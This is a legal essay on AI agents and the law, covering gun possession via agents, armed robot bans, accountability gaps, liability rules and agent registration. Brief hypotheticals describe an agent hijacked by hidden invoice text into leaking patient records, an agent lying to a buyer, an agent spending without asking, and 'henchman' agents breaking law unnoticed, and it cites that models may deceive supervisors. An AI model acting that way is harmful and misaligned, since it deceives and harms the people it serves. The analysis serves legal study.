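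Suppose Dr Ruiz is at a conference 800 miles away and her AI agent can unlock the gun safe at her house. She has constructive possession of the gun because she can open the safe by messaging the agent. The agent cannot legally possess the gun, because only a person can. But if her brother is staying at the house and the agent follows his instructions too, he also has the power to control the gun. If he has a felony conviction and intends to use that power, he may be committing a federal crime even if he has never touched the safe. A court applying *Henderson* would therefore need to know whose instructions the agent accepts, and the provider's records may show this better than any evidence in the house.

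State storage laws can define control more narrowly. Massachusetts requires owners to lock up a gun unless it is under the control of the owner or another authorized user. In 2011 a state appeals court held that this means being near enough to prevent unauthorized use immediately. While at the conference, Dr Ruiz would possess her gun but not have it under her control, so she could be breaking the law if her agent left the safe open. Software is not an authorized user, even if a camera and a fast lock may let it guard a gun better than an owner asleep beside it. The legislature would have to change the statute to make it one.

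### Firing

Self-defence rules vary between states, but a person may generally use deadly force only if she reasonably believes, at that moment, that she needs it to stop someone from killing or seriously injuring her or another person. This rule is hard to apply to a gun that fires while its owner is away or asleep, because she has no belief at that moment about the person it hits.

Courts dealt with such guns long before AI. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa. They boarded up its windows and doors over ten years of break-ins. In June 1967 they also rigged a spring gun in a bedroom to shoot anyone who triggered it. The next month Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg. Katko pleaded guilty to larceny, paid a $50 fine and sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $30,000, and Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the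 award.

The majority opinion in *Katko v. Briney* (Moore, 1971) relies on a rule from the Restatement of Torts that an owner may not do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not do in person. Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot a man for taking fruit jars, so he could not set a gun to do it. The dissenting judge thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure intruders or only to frighten them.

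*Katko* applies to more than simple traps. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) draws on it to discuss machines that guard property. If an armed machine shot a thief in Dr Ruiz's empty clinic, she could not escape liability by proving that its software had correctly identified a thief, because the Brineys were held liable even though their trap had hit a real thief.

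### When the owner could have fired

Suppose instead that Dr Ruiz is asleep at home when a man with a knife comes upstairs to kill her, and a gun controlled by software shoots him. If she had been awake, she could lawfully have shot him herself. *Katko* limits a device to what its owner could do in person, but it does not establish that a device may do everything its owner could.

Some arguments support extending her justification to the device. Moore quotes a leading textbook by William Prosser, which treats spring guns as privileged against anyone the landowner could lawfully injure in the same way if present. The tool view also supports the extension, because it treats the shot as hers. The attacker seems to have no fair complaint either, since he would have had none if she had woken up and shot him herself. A heavy sleeper, or someone whose hands are too weak to hold a gun, also has as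 much right to survive as anyone else.

Even this rule gives the owner of a device less protection than she would have if she fired the gun herself. A person who shoots because of a reasonable mistake is usually justified. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the owner of a device is protected only if the intrusion really was one that she could have met with deadly force. Suppose the man on the stairs is Dr Ruiz's brother, bringing up supper and a bread knife. A jury might accept that her mistake was reasonable if she shot him in the dark, but she would be liable if the device did, however reasonable the software's error.

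California's Supreme Court refused to apply Prosser's rule in criminal cases. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a trap gun in a garage had shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face. The court reasoned that someone who is present may realize that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". It also worried about the danger to children, firefighters and police officers. Moore's opinion lists earlier prosecutions that support this concern, including one over a policeman killed when he opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

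That objection is weaker against modern software, which may be able to recognize a uniform, give a warning and wait. It might well show more discretion than a frightened person at night.

Another objection applies however good the software is. In the English case *R v Dadson* (1850), a constable shot a man who was running away with stolen wood. The law allowed this only if the man was a felon. The man's earlier convictions made him one, but the constable didn't know about them, and the court upheld the constable's conviction. By the same reasoning, the attacker's knife cannot give Dr Ruiz a justification if she did not know he was in the house.

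She might reply that she formed the belief in advance, when she decided that anyone who came upstairs at night with a knife would be dangerous. A standing order for gloves also relies on a decision made in advance. But whether deadly force is necessary can change within a second, for instance if the man drops the knife or turns to leave, and she could not have judged that the week before. The objection therefore seems convincing in criminal law, although a jury might be very reluctant to convict a woman whose device had saved her life.

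| What happens | Who judged the danger | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Ruiz wakes up and shoots the man attacking her | She did | Justified |
| She is away, sees a man attacking her brother on live video, and fires a gun remotely | She did | Possibly justified as defence of another, though having the device may be a crime |
| A device shoots her attacker while she sleeps | No person | Uncertain; the authorities on traps conflict |
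| A device shoots a thief in her empty clinic | No person | Not justified, under *Katko* |

Some legislatures have made the question less important by banning the device. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), anyone who sets a spring gun "in any place" commits a crime if it can seriously injure the person who springs it. The section contains no exception for protecting life, and the crime is complete once the gun is set, whether or not an intruder arrives. It remains open whether a gun that software aims and fires counts as a "spring gun" or "trap".

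### Banning the machine

Legislatures acted early on hunting. By 2024, about 42 US states had banned hunting by remote control or with certain kinds of computer assistance, according to animallaw.info. A licensed hunter therefore generally has to be physically present with the gun.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Computer-assisted remote hunting prohibited* (2005) bans using a computer or software "to remotely control the aiming and discharging" of a weapon so that a person who is not there can hunt. If software chose the deer and fired by itself, a defendant could argue that he controlled neither the aiming nor the firing. The better reading is probably that he controlled both through the software, since otherwise the ban would apply to a hunter who aims and fires remotely but not to one who leaves both to software.

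The Illinois General Assembly's *Computer-assisted remote hunting; prohibition* (2007) also covers anyone who sells or provides the software or service, so it could apply to an AI agent's provider. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Remote Control or Internet Hunting Prohibited*, a violation is a misdemeanour for an individual but a felony for a company, with a possible additional civil penalty of at least $10,000.

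A 2018 federal statute bans civilians from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration has specifically authorized the flight. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Security Magazine reports that a dangerous weapon is any item used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. The statute does not cover robots on the ground.

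Massachusetts has considered a broader ban, *Bill H.5444*, which would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon. The bill expressly includes devices that respond to sensor data, so an owner could not avoid conviction by arguing that the machine had acted without a command. It has no exception for self-defence. Anyone convicted would serve at least 18 months, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

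The bill would let police use armed robots to deal with explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger, but these exceptions do not include shooting a suspect. They also do not seem to allow what police in Dallas did in 2016, when they killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026 (Ron Mariano, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills*, 2026). In mid-July, two weeks before the formal session was due to end, the bill was still with a Senate committee.

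California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because it restricted the police too much, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). A second attempt, *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), failed in February 2026. A New York bill would ban armed robots for civilians but not for the police or the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

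Other states are moving towards using armed drones in schools. *Three US states to deploy 60mph drones armed with pepper spray* (Tyson, 2026) describes a system meant to stop school shooters. Pepper spray might not count as a dangerous weapon under the federal drone ban, but the Massachusetts bill counts chemical irritants as weapons. If the bill became law, a private company could not operate these drones in Massachusetts, even to save pupils' lives, unless one of the bill's narrow exemptions applied.

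Providers can also act without waiting for a legislature. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a hobbyist who had used its software to make a rifle respond to spoken commands. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes the company as saying it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies". OpenAI did not have to show that he had broken any law or endangered anyone. But a provider can cut off only people who depend on its servers, not someone who runs a published model on his own computer.

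### Robots and the right to bear arms

A ban on armed robots could face a challenge under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to "keep and bear Arms". In *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, Terzian (2013) did not think that robotic weapons were arms yet, but saw no legal obstacle to their becoming arms. He found little constitutional basis for the view that the Amendment protects only weapons a person can carry in her hands.

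The Supreme Court later changed the test in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). A government defending a gun law must now show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Some eighteenth-century legislatures regulated traps, and in 1771 New Jersey imposed a fine of six pounds for setting a loaded gun to go off by itself. A state could cite that law to defend a ban on guns that software fires without a human decision.

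White (2026), in *From Muskets to Machine Guns?*, proposes a clearer historical rule, under which the Amendment protects storing and carrying weapons for "lawful confrontation". A machine that shoots an intruder while its owner is at a conference fits this rule poorly, since she is not confronting anyone. The New Jersey law is less help to a state that wants to ban a gun fired remotely by a person watching on video, because that person makes the decision herself and the machine is much closer to an ordinary gun.

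## Where authority outruns accountability

If a machine guarding Dr Ruiz's clinic shoots someone, the victim knows whom to sue. For other harms, it is harder to find someone to hold responsible. An accountability gap arises when an act done under someone's authority causes harm and the law cannot hold anyone responsible in the way it is meant to. The law may be meant to compensate a victim, punish a wrongdoer or stop an unfit professional from practising, and one act can leave a gap for one of these purposes but not the others.

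A dispute between two solvent companies over which one must pay is not a gap in this sense, because the victim will eventually get the money. The table gives a test case for each main form of gap.

| What goes wrong | Test case |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the intent that a crime requires | Dr Ruiz's agent sells her old ultrasound machine for $20,000 after telling the buyer that an engineer has just serviced it. This is false, and Dr Ruiz knows nothing about it. |
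| There is no licence to take away | An AI agent advises a tenant to ignore an eviction lawsuit, and he loses his home. |
| A human signs but cannot check | A hospital has one pharmacist approve 900 AI-drafted medication orders in an eight-hour shift. She misses an overdose. |
| The user is liable but cannot pay | Dr Ruiz's brother lets an agent control the heating in his empty flat. It turns the heating off during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the flat below suffers $200,000 of damage. |
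| The provider controls the agent, but the user bears its acts | After an overnight update, an agent stops asking before large purchases and spends $6,000 of a customer's money on a non-refundable booking. |
| An outsider takes over the agent | Hidden text in an invoice makes a clinic's agent send patients' records to a stranger whom nobody can trace. |

The pharmacist has 32 seconds for each order. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the pharmacist absorbs the blame and so protects the hospital and the software company. (Utah's named prescriber has the opposite arrangement, since her name is on the renewal but the state has promised not to discipline her for it.)

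More time would help the pharmacist only up to a point. Gabison and Xian (2025) warn in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that language models may flatter or deceive the people who supervise them, and that even users who can spot a defect may be unable to change the software.

### What ordinary law already covers

Sceptics can argue that ordinary tort and contract law already closes most of these gaps, and it does handle several of the test cases well. The ultrasound buyer can probably cancel the sale and get her $20,000 back, because contract law allows this for a material misrepresentation even if nobody meant to deceive her. The hospital normally has to pay for its pharmacist's carelessness, and it was arguably careless itself to give her 32 seconds per order. The clinic's patients can argue that the clinic should not have let software that reads strangers'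 invoices also send out medical records.

The software's unpredictability is not much of an excuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defendant only has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Anyone who lets software control the heating in winter can foresee a frozen pipe, even if no one can explain why the software turned the heating off.

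The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The effect is limited because, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have won with that argument, and plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims. The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, although two business groups had feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about the AI.

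In California, then, Dr Ruiz's brother could not defend himself by saying that the agent turned off the heating by itself. He could still argue that he had chosen a well-tested agent and had no reason to expect trouble.

That second defence exposes a weakness in the sceptical view. Suppose a clinic's receptionist carelessly tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. As her employer, the clinic has to pay for the harm even if it chose and trained her well. If an AI agent gives the same advice, the clinic may owe nothing unless it was careless in choosing or monitoring the software.

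An employer's automatic liability for its employees does not easily extend to AI agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this liability applies only when an employee has committed a tort, so a court would first have to find the software's behaviour tortious. A clinic could therefore reduce its liability by replacing its receptionist with software that makes the same mistakes.

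### When a crime requires a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a particular state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, recognizes four. They would apply to the false statement about the ultrasound machine like this:

- **Purpose:** Dr Ruiz wanted the agent to deceive the buyer.
- **Knowledge:** She knew that it was telling buyers something false.
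- **Recklessness:** She knew of a serious risk that it would, and ignored it.
- **Negligence:** She was unaware of that risk but should have noticed it.

Fraud generally requires an intent to deceive. If Dr Ruiz told the agent to lie, using software would be no defence, because criminal law has long treated someone who commits a crime through an innocent helper as guilty of it. If she suspected that the agent was lying and deliberately avoided reading its log, a court might treat her as if she had known. But if she neither knew nor suspected, no one is guilty of fraud.

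The buyer can still get her money back, so the gap is in punishment. That may be acceptable for a single sale in which nobody behaved badly. It is more worrying if a company uses software for work its employees used to do. Under American law, a company usually has criminal intent only if one of its employees does. If a company's AI agents tell 10,000 buyers the same lie, there may be no employee who knew.

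O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts look for the state of mind in the software itself. They argue that many mental states in law are partly a matter of function. An intention, for example, is largely a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. A court could treat information given to the software as something the software "knew". It could also read the software's written reasoning much as it would a person's account of her actions, though that reasoning may not accurately show how the software reached its decision. In some cases researchers might also be able to examine the model's internal workings.

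*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person.

These methods could help courts describe what happened, for example by distinguishing a deliberate lie from a typing error, but they don't identify anyone to punish. If a court finds that the agent "intended" to deceive the ultrasound buyer, it still cannot send the agent to prison, and imprisoning Dr Ruiz for the agent's intention would be unjust.

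### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that today's AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. They argue roughly as follows:

1. When the law asks what a person actually knew or intended, it often does so to protect human liberty. For example, American law makes it hard for a public figure to win a defamation case, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak.
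2. Software has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it.
3. So the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
4. It should also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, even where it would require a human wrongdoer to have acted knowingly or on purpose.
5. Where the law already demands more than this of a human, it should demand the same when software does the job. A company that uses AI to manage clients' money, for instance, would still owe them a fiduciary's care.

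Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. This principle would make the clinic as accountable for its software as for a receptionist, but only if courts compare the software's advice with that of a reasonable receptionist. If they ask only whether the clinic took reasonable care in choosing the software, the clinic still escapes liability. Ayres and Balkin write of holding both the software and the people behind it to objective standards, which gives some support to either approach, but the comparison with the receptionist fits their principle better.

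The second step is less convincing when the defendant is a user. Fear of a lawsuit may stop Dr Ruiz from using the software, even though it doesn't silence the software itself. Letting prosecutors convict her of fraud for monitoring her agent carelessly would threaten the liberty that the first step sets out to protect. An objective standard is much easier to defend when the defendant only has to pay compensation or give up a profit.

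Ayres and Balkin point to a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that did not become law. It would have removed the need to prove scienter but excused defendants who took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Under such a rule, a trader like Coscia could not escape liability just by showing that his program had learned to spoof without being told to.

A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 applies a similar approach to a developer. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident that involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. On that theory, a court would judge the company's conduct and need not decide whether any software intended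 an attack. Rules about users are not enough, because when a company causes harm while testing its own model, there may be no customer to blame.

### Who pays for a $200,000 flood?

Objective standards still leave a victim unpaid if everyone took reasonable care, or if the person who didn't has no money. Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm even if they weren't careless. It could fall on the deployer, meaning whoever put the agent to work, or on the company that made the agent.

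In the burst-pipe case, suppose that Dr Ruiz's brother can pay at most $30,000 and that the provider is rich. The agent had controlled his heating safely for two winters. Nobody has insurance unless the rule requires it. If the flat were in the EU, the neighbour could use *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software.

| Rule | Brother pays | Provider pays | Insurer pays | Neighbour loses |
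|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, and nobody was careless | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability for the deployer | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $170,000 |
| The same, with compulsory insurance | His premium | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| EU directive, if the agent was defective | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| EU directive, if it was not defective and nobody was careless | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

Under strict liability for the deployer, the brother pays all he can and the neighbour still bears 85% of the loss. The brother also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose such a flood happens once in 10,000 winters, so that the average cost is $20 per winter, and a sensor costing $10 per winter would prevent it. The sensor is worth buying, but the brother can lose no more than $30,000, so the risk costs him only $3 per winter on average and he is better off without the sensor. Compulsory insurance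 would correct this if the insurer charged $20 per winter to cover the flat without the sensor and almost nothing with it.

A strict rule that applied only to AI could also discourage useful delegation. Suppose the brother's old thermostat failed three times as often as the agent, but he owed nothing for its failures unless he was careless. He might go back to the thermostat to avoid liability, which would put his neighbour in more danger.

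Gabison and Xian discuss the argument that the provider should be strictly liable because it can usually prevent a fault more cheaply than the user can. Providers may object that they cannot anticipate everything customers will do with an agent, so they would take on a risk they cannot measure. One answer is to let providers and users divide the risk by contract. That would work between the brother and the provider, but the neighbour never had a contract with either of them.

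### What the EU directive covers

The directive applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, although free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as a business. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The neighbour would usually have to prove the defect, but a court will presume one if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. An agent turning off the heating in a frost for no reason looks like such a malfunction.

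If the product was defective, the provider cannot reduce what it owes the neighbour by showing that the brother was also careless, though it might be able to recover some of the money from him. It also cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service. If its update caused the problem, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the software was safe when the customer first got it. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, and providers of new kinds of AI will probably use this defence often.

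In the pharmacist's case, if the software that drafted the overdose was defective, these rules let the patient claim the full loss from its maker, even though the pharmacist signed off without catching the mistake. But the directive does not protect the pharmacist's licence.

The other test cases fare badly, because the directive covers only three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
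- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally

The ultrasound buyer and the customer with the $6,000 booking lost only money, so they get nothing under the directive. The tenant can't claim for losing his home, because the home wasn't damaged. The patients whose records went to a stranger can claim only if the leak caused a medically recognized illness, because copying data doesn't destroy or corrupt it. But if a hijacker had turned off the brother's heating by exploiting a security defect in the agent, the provider would have to pay for all the flood damage, because an outsider's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

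Lost money is the most likely harm from agents that shop, book and trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its client to bear an AI agent's losses, and that the directive would not change this. American tort law has a similar limit, because people generally have no duty to avoid accidentally causing purely financial losses. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legislators could relax this limit for agents that act unlawfully. That would help the ultrasound buyer more than the customer with the booking, because booking a trip is lawful.

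The customer's best option is a contract claim, but the provider's terms may rule it out. It would be fairer to stop providers from disclaiming liability for financial losses that their updates cause, at least up to some limit. The provider chose the update and could have tested it, whereas the customer was asleep and could not intervene.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with fault-based claims. Its main tools were lighter evidence requirements, court orders for information from AI providers, and a presumption of causation in some cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025, having seen "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025).

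Some European politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the case for new rules with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei and notes that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate. Members of the European Parliament are split, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," a Green member argued.

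Even the rules the EU has adopted depend on national laws to take effect. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament.

The United States has no equivalent nationwide rule for software. Gabison and Xian explain that software has features of both a product and a service. Suppliers of products often face strict liability, whereas suppliers of services are usually liable only if they were careless. As an agent takes over more of its user's decisions, it more closely resembles a service, so its provider's liability could decrease.

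### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should prevent some of these harms by building AI agents that serve the user but refuse to break important laws for her. The law would place duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights or making them legal persons.

An "AI henchman" is an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user and it expects to get away with it. Making users pay for the harm their agents wrongfully cause gives a henchman a reason to avoid harm that a victim could trace, but little reason to avoid harm that nobody would notice. This is a good argument against relying on lawsuits alone.

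An agent that followed the law on fraud would have looked for a service record before describing the ultrasound machine, or left the claim out. It might also have refused to send medical records to a stranger, unless the hidden text had convinced it that the request was lawful. But obeying the law does little to prevent accidents, because turning off the heating in an empty flat and making an expensive booking are both legal. An agent with duties but no money also could not compensate anyone.

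The proposal would sometimes make agents less useful. Some states let tenants withhold rent over serious defects in their homes, but an agent that isn't sure whether the rule applies might refuse to help a tenant who is entitled to withhold it. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws agents should have to follow. They give priority to the most basic ones, such as the core of criminal law, and are open to letting agents take some legal risks.

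To enforce a requirement that AI agents follow the law, a legislature could treat using an agent that would break the law for its user as negligence in itself. A victim would then not have to prove anything more about the user's conduct. The law could also let a victim cancel a contract that such an agent had induced her to sign, and require developers to show that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it in a high-stakes role.

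O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about this last requirement for government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits and an agent that obeyed any order could be very dangerous. They worry that requiring approval for private agents could restrict innovation and personal liberty. They also consider a milder rule for the private sector, which seems a reasonable place to start for an agent that buys gloves. Developers would disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how well the agents do in tests.

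### Registration and insurance

Some AI agents may have no identifiable person behind them. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem. The law has recognized nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced.

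Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent to at least one identified legal person, with machine-readable rules about what it may do and a way to revoke its authority. They point out that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. A website or bank could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

Registration could partly make up for the missing licence in the tenant's case. If an agent repeatedly gave dangerous legal advice, a regulator could suspend its registration, as it could suspend a lawyer. Suspension would work only if the provider could not register the same model under a new name. Registration would also help the clinic's patients identify the company behind the agent that leaked their records, but it would not help them find the stranger, who has no reason to register anything.

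Registration does not ensure that the responsible person can pay for damage, so it works best with compulsory insurance, as for cars. Blycha and colleagues warn that if legislators impose strict liability on deployers without a practical way to manage and insure the risk, people may stop using agents. But insurance is harder to price for AI agents than for cars. Car crashes are mostly independent, whereas one faulty update could turn off the heating in 1,000 flats on the same frosty night. If pipes burst in every flat and each flood cost $200,000, insurers would owe $200 million.

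Requiring insurance for every agent would also be wasteful, because an agent that only compares glove prices can do very little damage. A better rule would cover agents that control physical equipment or can spend more than a certain amount. The EU directive allows another solution when the company liable for a defective product is insolvent or no longer exists. Member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. An industry fund would spare ordinary users the paperwork, though careful providers might pay for damage caused by reckless ones.

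A register could also create new moral crumple zones. If a hospital could register its drafting software in the pharmacist's name, the regulator could blame her for the next overdose even though she would still have only 32 seconds to check each order. The register should name whoever can change or stop the agent. For the pharmacist's software, that means both the hospital, which sets her workload and can switch the system off, and the provider, which can correct the model.
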